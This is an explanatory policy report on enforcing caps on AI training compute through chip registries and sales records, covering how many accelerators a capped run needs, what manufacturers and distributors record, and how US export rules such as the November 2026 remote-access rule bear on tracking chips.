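# Chip registries and sales records as a way to enforce caps on training compute

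## Compute caps and why enforcers would count chips

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. No government has enacted one. Researchers and campaigners have proposed caps to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and support for slowing down has spread into the industry. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses the letter.

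To enforce a cap, a regulator has to find out who has trained, or could train, a model above the limit. Under one proposal, owners of the specialised chips needed for training would list them in an official register, and the regulator would compare the entries with the sales records of the companies that make and trade the chips.

### Training compute, accelerators and clusters

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers, using huge quantities of text or other data, to improve the outputs. The work is almost entirely multiplication and addition. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The totals are so large that writers give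 them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^26 is a hundred times as much. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed.

Regulators are interested in training compute because it roughly tracks what a model can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites data showing that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Developers paid for that growth because larger training runs reliably produced better models.

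Ordinary processors are too slow for this work, so developers use accelerators, also called AI chips, which are built for the arithmetic of AI. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Developers therefore connect thousands of accelerators with fast network links to form a cluster that can train one model. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Because accelerators differ in speed, policy writers count them in H100 equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two.

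### Caps and reporting thresholds

Several laws already use training compute to decide which developers must disclose information and take precautions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the risks. California's SB 53 applies from 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Both laws allow developers to train past these thresholds, whereas a cap would prohibit it.

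A registration threshold is an amount of hardware above which an owner or site must declare it, whatever the hardware is doing. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to declare any single-site cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The order also required them to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

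Proposals for a real cap have mostly taken the form of draft treaties. Miotti and Wasil wrote an early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), modelled partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has called for a hard cap on training together with a limit on how fast finished models may run. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent AI more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be built safely. There Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three tiers:

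- Training above 10^24 FLOP is prohibited.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP is free of oversight.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement, because 50 to 100 of those were already above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and the weights of many are public. To close obvious loopholes, the draft also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. It counts FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or as raw operations in the format used, whichever figure is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching number formats.

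The 10^24 FLOP limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the limit should err on the low side because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires.

The right level for a cap has also been falling. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given capability drop about threefold each year, and the size of cluster a regulator must watch drops with them. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10^26 threshold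 can miss capable models, and that since June the company has recommended 10^25 for regulation.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that depends on verifying compute. Another user replied that the word "most" allows for the strongest models having used more. The disclosure undermines a cap at 10^26 more than caps in general, since the MIRI draft sets its cap a hundred times lower. But a lower cap takes fewer chips to break, and a small number of chips is easier to keep out of the records.

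Some recent proposals limit something other than training compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees value in the measure but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Counting chips would not show whether a company complied with either limit, because both depend on how the company uses hardware it openly owns.

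### The case for counting chips

A training run leaves few traces outside the building where it happens. It produces a file, which the owner can easily copy or keep secret. Satellite pictures can show large data centres, but Sastry and colleagues note that most of these hold general-purpose computers, and that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Even with access to the machines, an inspector could tell little about the purpose of the whole computation from the elementary instructions that reach a chip.

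Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. One reason they give is that better distributed training will let many sites work as one, so no single site has to look large. They would still monitor data centres, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

The approach works because training compute is the product of how many chips a developer has, how fast they run and for how long. A developer with few chips can reach a high total only by running them for a long time. Scher and colleagues therefore let groups of up to 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, stay outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and would need almost two years to reach the prohibited 10^24.

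Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, namely data, algorithms and skilled people.

- **Detectable.** Large clusters need thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and cooling, and industrial buildings that usually require permits.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. A published algorithm has neither feature.
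- **Quantifiable.** An official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network bandwidth.
- **Concentrated in supply.** One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90 percent in early 2024.

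For a regulator working from records, the last two matter most. Power lines and cooling towers help someone searching from the air, but a regulator checking records needs units that can be counted and a complete starting total. If nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of factories, the factories' output provides that total, and every later entry has to add up to it. Sastry and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could build a secret plant to make untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art. But supply is less concentrated after chips leave the factory. Server makers, distributors, cloud companies and second-hand dealers all handle them, and each sale adds another party whose records the regulator must trust or check.

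### Registries without devices on the chip

A chip registry is an official record of each accelerator's identity, owner, location and transfers, where a transfer is any change of owner, holder or location that the registry would have to record. In the version that Sastry and colleagues outline, producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors check the ledger for diversion, the movement of chips to a user or place other than the one declared. Published designs differ on who must register and how often, but all of them depend on having more than one record of the same chip, so that a seller's invoice can reveal chips that the buyer did not declare.

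Many writers would go further and have the chip itself report or restrict its use. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes several such tools. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signed messages from a known station, since no reply can travel faster than light. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. It could also require a licence for a set amount of computation and stop once that amount was used up. An approach based on registries and sales records does without such location checks, metering and licensing, though human inspectors may still visit a site and compare the machines with the entries.

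Counting chips is attractive mainly because nobody has to design or install anything. Scher and Thiergart expect location checks to need new chips or a second processor beside each existing one. They also expect the checks to need better protection for the secret key a chip uses to sign its messages, because a thief who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. They think most of the verification methods they survey need years of research, while inspectors could start counting chips at once. However, they think one kind of tamper-resistant add-on could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, and Aguirre points out that modern phones already contain comparable security hardware.

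Chips already sold are a harder problem for the device-based approach. An inspector cannot fit a device to a chip that nobody can find, and Scher and colleagues observe that an owner who dislikes a software update can decline to install it. They also reject the argument that old chips will soon stop mattering because new ones will far outnumber them. The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, since ten thousand missing H100s can do the same work however many newer chips are monitored. A government that wanted devices on every chip would therefore need a reliable list of chips first.

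A records-only system shows who has chips but not how they use them. A company with 50,000 properly registered accelerators could exceed a cap without falsifying any records. Cloud companies also own much of the computing power and rent it out, so the registered owner is often not the firm doing the training. Scher and colleagues treat their register as one of several layers, alongside physical inspection and monitoring of what the chips do. A registry alone can identify who has enough chips to break a cap and make it harder to amass undeclared ones.

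### Evidence from export controls

No registry has ever enforced a compute cap, so most of the evidence on how well records track chips comes from US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. Since October 2022 its rules have restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China. They sort chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation (989 times 16, or 15,824, for an H100). Sellers have had to find out who their customers are, and smugglers have had strong reasons to deceive them, so the resulting cases are a useful test of how reliable records are when buyers lie. But the rules restrict who may hold chips, while a cap would limit how much anyone may train. Under the export rules, an American company can lawfully buy 100,000 accelerators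 and run them for as long as it likes. One H100 delivered to a prohibited buyer breaks those rules, but it threatens a cap only if it is used together with a great many others. Smuggling cases can show how chips disappear from records and how long officials take to notice. To enforce a cap with records alone, a regulator would also have to find any cluster big enough to break it.

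## How many chips it takes to break a cap

A regulator searching for clusters big enough to break a cap has to know how big that is. A short formula gives the answer:

N = C / (p × u × t)

Here N is the number of chips, C is the cap in FLOP, p is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and t is the run time in seconds. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 1 because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Multiplying p, u and t gives the work one chip does during the run, and dividing C by the result gives N.

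For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, p is 9.89 × 10^14. At a utilisation of 0.4, the chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a developer would need about 325 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in that time. The number rises in proportion to the cap, to 3,250 chips for 10^25, 32,500 for 10^26 and 325,000 for 10^27. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, the chips for a 10^24 run would cost around $10 million and those for a 10^26 run around $1 billion.

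Utilisation is the least certain input. Scher and colleagues use 0.5, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that level, 260 H100s would be enough for 10^24 FLOP. A developer who spread the run over several poorly connected sites might manage only 0.2 and would need 650 H100s.

### Run time, chip generation and precision

The number of chips a developer needs falls in proportion to the length of the training run. A year-long run needs about a quarter as many chips as a 90-day run, so 80 H100s are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year.

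Breaking a cap also takes fewer chips if the chips are newer. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a little over twice the speed of an H100. Its newer Rubin chip reaches about 4 × 10^15.

Developers can speed up training further by using less precise numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and most accelerators can process twice as many per second. Rounding errors can spoil a training run, so developers usually keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In backslashN's forum thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that Rubin gains much more from the switch than earlier chips, running about 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

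The table gives the approximate number of chips for each cap, with utilisation fixed at 0.4.

| Chip, number format and run time | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 90 days | 325 | 3,250 | 32,500 | 325,000 |
| H100, 16-bit, one year | 80 | 802 | 8,020 | 80,200 |
| H100, 8-bit, 90 days | 162 | 1,620 | 16,200 | 162,000 |
| B200, 16-bit, 90 days | 143 | 1,430 | 14,300 | 143,000 |
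| Rubin, 16-bit, 90 days | 80 | 804 | 8,040 | 80,400 |
| Rubin, 8-bit, 90 days | 18 | 184 | 1,840 | 18,400 |
| Rubin, 8-bit, one year | 5 | 45 | 453 | 4,530 |

The chip counts in the last two rows are probably too low. Memory and network links have not sped up as much as 8-bit arithmetic, so a Rubin chip is likely to spend more of its time waiting for data, and few developers could run every step at 8 bits. Even so, the number of chips needed to break a given cap can vary more than tenfold, depending on the hardware and how long the developer is willing to train.

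The 8-bit rows also assume that the law counts each 8-bit operation as one FLOP. If it counted each as half a 16-bit operation, the gain on an H100 would disappear, because the chip does twice as many operations at 8 bits and each counts for half. On a Rubin, the developer would still do 2.2 times as much counted work at 8 bits as at 16. Because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses whichever count is higher, a regulator working under it should use the chip's fastest usable format in the formula.

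### Why the registration threshold has to be lower

Suppose a regulator enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP required registration only from owners of 325 or more H100s, the number needed to reach the cap in 90 days. Someone with 324 would not have to register and could reach the cap by running them a few hours longer. The threshold has to be low enough that an owner just below it would need more time to reach the cap than a violator would be willing to wait. If a violator would wait up to a year, the threshold for H100s has to be below 80.

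A slow training run uses methods that are out of date by the time it finishes. Suppose a violator has a fixed stock of chips and a deadline, and cannot change the training method after the run begins. Starting later leaves less time for training but allows the use of better algorithms. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the best run length is 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, it is about two and a half years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research on algorithms to slow this progress. If the restrictions worked, long runs on few chips would become more attractive to a violator.

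The threshold in that draft, 16 H100 equivalents, is about a twentieth of the number needed to reach the cap in 90 days. Sixteen H100s would reach the cap in two years using 8-bit arithmetic at a utilisation of 0.5, or in five years using 16-bit arithmetic at 0.4. The draft also counts memory, so a group whose accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the amount on 16 H100s, is over the limit even if its chips are slow.

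A violator might try to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster into small groups. Twenty-one groups of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. To prevent this, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a building, work together on a task or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Even with this rule, an inspector would have to discover that the groups were connected.

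A lower cap would give more protection but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By these estimates, a regulator could probably find a cluster able to break a 10^26 cap with 90 days of training, but might well miss one able to break a 10^24 cap.

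The exemption for 16 chips works less well for the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. With the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, 16 H100s reach that limit in 73 days, so an owner could exceed it without having to declare any chips.

Algorithmic progress also shrinks the margin. If the threefold annual improvement continued for three years, a developer could match the capability of today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Twelve H100s could do that much computation in 90 days, so the chip threshold would have to fall along with the compute cap. The draft allows its technical body to change both, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100 equivalents as a possible lower threshold.

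### Converting a legal threshold into chips

Some laws, such as US export rules, state hardware limits in total processing performance (TPP) rather than in number of chips. In November 2026, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China and certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, or about 333 B200s.

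BIS did not design this threshold to enforce a compute cap. At a utilisation of 0.4, 760 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under 40 days and 10^25 in just over a year. A registration threshold at this level would therefore be far too high for the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose, and barely low enough for a cap of 10^25. Owners could not avoid it simply by using several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster.

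TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, to allow for different number formats. Most chips do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is nearly the same at 8 bits as at 16. Rubin's TPP, however, is about 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits, and US rules use the highest value.

A register that counts chips in H100 equivalents depends on how that unit is defined. Scher and colleagues define it by either the 16-bit speed or the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100. A Rubin chip equals about four H100s by 16-bit speed and nearly nine by TPP, so an owner could keep three Rubin chips outside monitoring under the 16-bit definition but only one under the TPP definition.

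### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats training as a single run with a known total. This was a fair approximation when developers spent nearly all their training compute on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European officials drafted the AI Act. Developers now also spend large amounts of compute on later stages and on producing training data with other models, and regulations often don't count this compute.

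Reinforcement learning is the most important of the later stages. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this kind. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The comparison between the two companies is rough because they use different data to measure pretraining and ran the capability tests differently.

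If a cap covered only pretraining, the chip counts in the table would be a poor guide to how capable a model those chips could produce. An owner of 325 H100s could stop just short of 10^24 FLOP after 90 days, then use the same chips for a year of reinforcement learning, adding up to four times the pretraining compute. If the cap covers both stages, the formula still works, but utilisation is likely to be lower, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which usually makes poor use of their arithmetic speed.

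The draft by Scher and colleagues counts both stages, but some cases remain unclear. Using an existing model to write training text does not change any parameters, so that compute may not count, even though it improves the next model.

Repeated fine-tuning raises a similar problem. The limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to a post-training run, and the draft's definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on one model count together. If each run counts separately, a developer could stay within the limit each time and still pass a total of 10^24 FLOP in eleven runs. About 33 H100s could complete each run in 90 days. A cap on the total for each model, including the models it descends from, would prevent this, but the regulator would need a history of the model as well as a count of the chips.

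### Estimates for current models

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so most published figures are outsiders' estimates. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the company's December 2026 disclosure had a competitive downside, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported.

Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models with public weights released in 2025. By the formula, training in 90 days would take about 1,300 H100s for DeepSeek-R1 and 1,600 for gpt-oss-120B.

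The most capable models take more. Kaplan gave a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models, and according to backslashN, that figure includes reinforcement learning. Each of those models therefore took no more compute than 32,500 H100s can supply in 90 days, or about 8,000 in a year.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After the disclosure he revised this to about 25,000 H100s working at 16 bits. Both guesses fit the formula if the run lasted 90 days at a utilisation of 0.4, which gives 3.1 × 10^26 operations for the first and 7.7 × 10^25 for the second. He halved his estimate of the number of chips, which indicates how uncertain outsiders are even about widely used models.

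Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0, which would take about 97,500 H100s for 90 days. He expects the company's next large model, due to begin pretraining in January 2027, to need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 490,000 H100s, or 120,000 Rubin chips at 16 bits.

A violator could match a frontier model's abilities with less compute than its developer used. Nesov thinks training methods that became available in 2026 cut the requirement about threefold, so a new model as good as Fable 5.0 would still need around 10^26 FLOP. On that estimate, a secret project would need about 32,500 H100s to train such a model in 90 days, a hundred times as many as it would need to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A developer that only just exceeds a strict cap would therefore still be far from matching the most capable models.

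## What sellers record and must report today

Companies already record the chips they make, ship and repair so they can collect payment and honour warranties. A regulator looking for 325 undeclared H100s could start with these records, but no single company holds a chip's full history, and governments see only parts of it.

### From the factory to the first user

An H100 begins at TSMC as part of a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimetres across that holds about 60 such chips. Each bare chip, or die, goes to a packaging line, where TSMC or a specialist firm mounts it beside stacks of fast memory. A contract manufacturer fixes the package to a module, a circuit board that supplies power and connections. Most H100 modules go in sets of eight onto a larger board. A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell builds a complete machine around that board and sells it to a cloud company, or to a distributor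 that supplies smaller customers.

| Step | Who holds the record | What it usually contains | Who normally cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC | Batch and wafer numbers, the designer's order, quantity | Server makers, distributors, users |
| Packaging | TSMC or a packaging firm | Dies received, working packages shipped, scrap | Server makers, distributors, users |
| Module assembly | Nvidia and its contract manufacturer | Serial number and test results for each module | Distributors, customs officers |
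| Server assembly | Server maker | Server serial number, parts list, buyer, delivery address | TSMC, other server makers |
| Distribution | Distributor | Model, quantity, price, billing address, delivery address | TSMC, the government of the importing country |
| First use | Data centre owner | Asset list, position in the building, repairs | Everyone outside, except when the owner makes a warranty claim |

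The counts at the first two steps do not match, because some dies are faulty. The share that works, called the yield, is a trade secret. If a factory made a million dies and reported that 80 percent worked when the real figure was 81 percent, 10,000 good chips would be missing from its books. A regulator using factory output as the starting total would need to check yield and scrap as well as shipments.

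From module assembly onward, the records can identify individual chips. Nvidia gives each data-centre module a serial number, which a technician can read from the label or with a standard software command. The server maker installs eight modules in a server and gives the server its own serial number. It can keep a parts list that links the modules' serial numbers to the server's, but the invoice, shipping papers and warranty are generally for the server as a whole.

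An invoice for 41 servers may therefore cover 328 H100s, enough to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, without listing any chips. Newer hardware comes in larger units. Nvidia sells a rack that holds 72 chips of the B200 generation, so a sales record showing a quantity of two would cover 144 chips, just over the 143 needed to break the same cap.

Repairs further weaken the connection between a server's serial number and its chips, because the server keeps its number when a technician replaces a failed module. A registry that recorded only servers would miss both the replacement and whatever happened to the old module, which a workshop might repair and sell.

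Warranty claims are some of the best evidence of where a chip ended up, since the owner has to give a serial number and an address to get a replacement. But someone hiding chips can avoid making claims. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export there.

Nvidia does not always know who the final buyer is. Its direct customers include server makers and distributors, and it classes the companies that buy from them as indirect customers in its annual reports. Nvidia estimates the revenue from each large indirect customer using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. A regulator with all of Nvidia's invoices would still need the server makers' and distributors' records to learn where many of the chips went.

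### Billing and delivery addresses

Sales records often contain different billing and delivery addresses. In Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, Singapore made up 18 percent of revenue by billing location, or about $23.7 billion, but shipments there made up less than 2 percent, or under $2.6 billion. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and almost always have the products delivered elsewhere. Using billing location to track chips would therefore have placed more than $21 billion of hardware in the wrong country.

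Nvidia reported in August 2025 that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of its billed revenue in the quarter to July, and that over 99 percent of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States. This makes large-scale diversion through Singapore invoices less likely. However, the figures show where customers are based but not where the servers are, and an American cloud company may put them in Malaysia or Norway.

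The remaining share is a small percentage but could still represent many chips. Revenue billed to Singapore was about $10 billion that quarter. If nearly all of it was for data-centre computing, 1 percent would be about $100 million, enough to buy about 3,200 H100s. That is roughly ten times the number needed to break a 10^24 cap in 90 days.

The sums have since grown, with Nvidia reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $107.6 billion from data centres. At that rate, if 1% of data-centre revenue is assigned to the wrong country, the error covers over $1 billion of hardware in three months.

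A delivery address is more useful to a regulator than a billing address, but it may not be where the chips end up. Nvidia's modules often go first to a factory in Taiwan or Mexico that builds servers. The finished servers may then go to a distributor's warehouse or a freight company. A regulator has to trace the shipments to the final delivery to find the data centre.

### What outsiders can work out

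Researchers without access to these private records estimate chip sales from public ones. Epoch AI does the most detailed work of this kind. Its researchers take a company's revenue from AI chips, split it among the chip models on sale, and divide each part by an estimated average price. Because companies rarely publish prices or the mix of models sold, the researchers repeat the calculation with many plausible values and publish a range around the central estimate. They also estimate who owns the chips, using capital spending, company statements, and reports about orders from the press and analysts.

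Estimates of chip sales based on revenue depend on the assumed price per chip. Suppose a fifth of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue came from networking equipment, leaving about $86 billion for accelerators. That would buy 1.9 million chips at an average price of $45,000, or nearly 2.5 million at $35,000. These prices are illustrative, but the $10,000 difference changes the count by about 550,000 chips.

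Estimates of this kind are accurate enough to compare the United States with China, or one cloud company with another. They could also reveal a false declaration by a very large owner, but a few tens of thousands of missing chips would fall within the margin of error. Epoch AI's ownership estimates also describe companies rather than buildings, and they work best for the largest buyers. They would group a small firm with 500 accelerators with the remaining owners.

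Customs data offer a separate check. Taiwan, for example, publishes its exports by product type and destination, and a sudden jump in server shipments to one country can suggest diversion. But the customs categories are broad. One for computers may cover both a server with eight H100s and a server with none, and the declarations generally give value, weight and quantity but not chip serial numbers. Some countries' shipment-level records, which name the importer and exporter, are for sale. The United States makes many sea cargo records public but not air cargo records, and valuable servers often travel by air.

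Companies exporting controlled chips from the United States file an electronic declaration with the US government that includes the recipient, the destination and the export-control category. The law keeps these filings confidential. They also don't cover much of the trade, because a server built in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia, for example, isn't exported from the United States.

### Chips that companies make for themselves

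All these methods depend on somebody selling the chip. Google's TPUs are the main exception. Google designs them with the chip company Broadcom, TSMC makes them, and Google installs most of them in its own data centres. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own accelerators. The factory and the design partner have records of these chips, and Broadcom invoices Google, but there is no sale to a final user.

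Outsiders therefore have to estimate the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and assumptions about cost, and these estimates are more uncertain than those for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic alone announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to start running in 2026. Google connects up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs, released in 2025, in one system. By the formula for training compute, such a system would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 33 hours at a utilisation of 0.4.

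Some TPUs are now sold. Broadcom's chief executive said in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of complete TPU racks. An auditor could look for the invoice and delivery address for such an order. A registry that began with sales to users would miss the TPUs that Google keeps. To include them, it would have to count chips leaving the packaging line and require Google to report where each one went.

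### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of accelerators. US rules restrict what it may buy but do not require it to report what it produces or sells. The Chinese government could demand those records, and a treaty with China could make them available to inspectors. A registry run only by the United States and its allies would have to rely on estimates of Huawei's production and sales.

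Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies around 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's upper limit.

A 910C has about four-fifths of the 16-bit speed of an H100, so about 410 of them could break a 10^24 FLOP cap in 90 days. The two estimates for 2025 differ by around 100,000 chips, and both were forecasts. Counting the chips Huawei actually shipped would require records from its factories or customers.

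### Duties under US export law

Outside China, most legal duties to know who receives advanced chips come from US export law. Exporters must keep transaction records for five years and give them to BIS on request, but they do not routinely submit them. BIS usually learns about a sale beforehand only if the seller needs a licence, because the application identifies the buyer and the intended user.

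Sellers must check who owns a buyer as well as where it is located. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exports to a company in any country need a licence if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement had existed since November 2023. Someone selling servers to a Singapore company therefore has to trace its owners up to the ultimate parent, and BIS depends on the seller to do this correctly.

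Some licences set conditions on total sales. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews applications to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Exporters must certify, among other things, that they will send China no more than half the volume they sell to American customers. This certification lets BIS compare quantities, but it does not record where each chip goes afterwards.

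BIS also regulates the start of the supply chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out what chip factories and packaging firms must find out about the companies whose designs they make. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has the right approval or there is other evidence to the contrary, such as a low transistor count. The rule also requires reports to BIS on work for some designers that lack full approval. These duties apply where records are most concentrated and can help a chip registry establish who ordered a chip, but they end long before the chip is used in a data centre.

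### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, a company that could not legally buy American chips could often rent them, because BIS did not treat providing computing power over a network as an export. BIS reached that conclusion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company, for example, could use accelerators in a foreign data centre even where sending it the same chips would have required a licence.

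BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026. One main part of the rule covers chips going to certain countries, and the other covers data centres, wherever they are, that serve certain customers.

The country part of the rule now requires sellers to have a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers all five to present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including those under arms embargoes.

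Sellers do not need this licence if the recipient or final user has its headquarters in the United States or has an American ultimate parent, but they must send BIS a report instead. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence. This report is the closest thing in the rule to a registry entry. But the reporting duty applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, so the same company can move chips between two buildings in Texas without telling BIS. A sale to a German company in Germany also ordinarily requires neither a licence nor a report.

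A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to look. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

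When applying the threshold, BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This test depends on how the sites operate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also uses a measurable network speed, which is easier to check but gives a violator an exact figure to stay under.

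The BIS test leaves some room for dispute over which sites count as linked. Suppose an operator had three sites and provided 11,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies at each. It would need a licence under this part of the rule only if the sites counted as linked, which would bring the total to almost three times the threshold. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how sites are added together to be important subjects for public comment.

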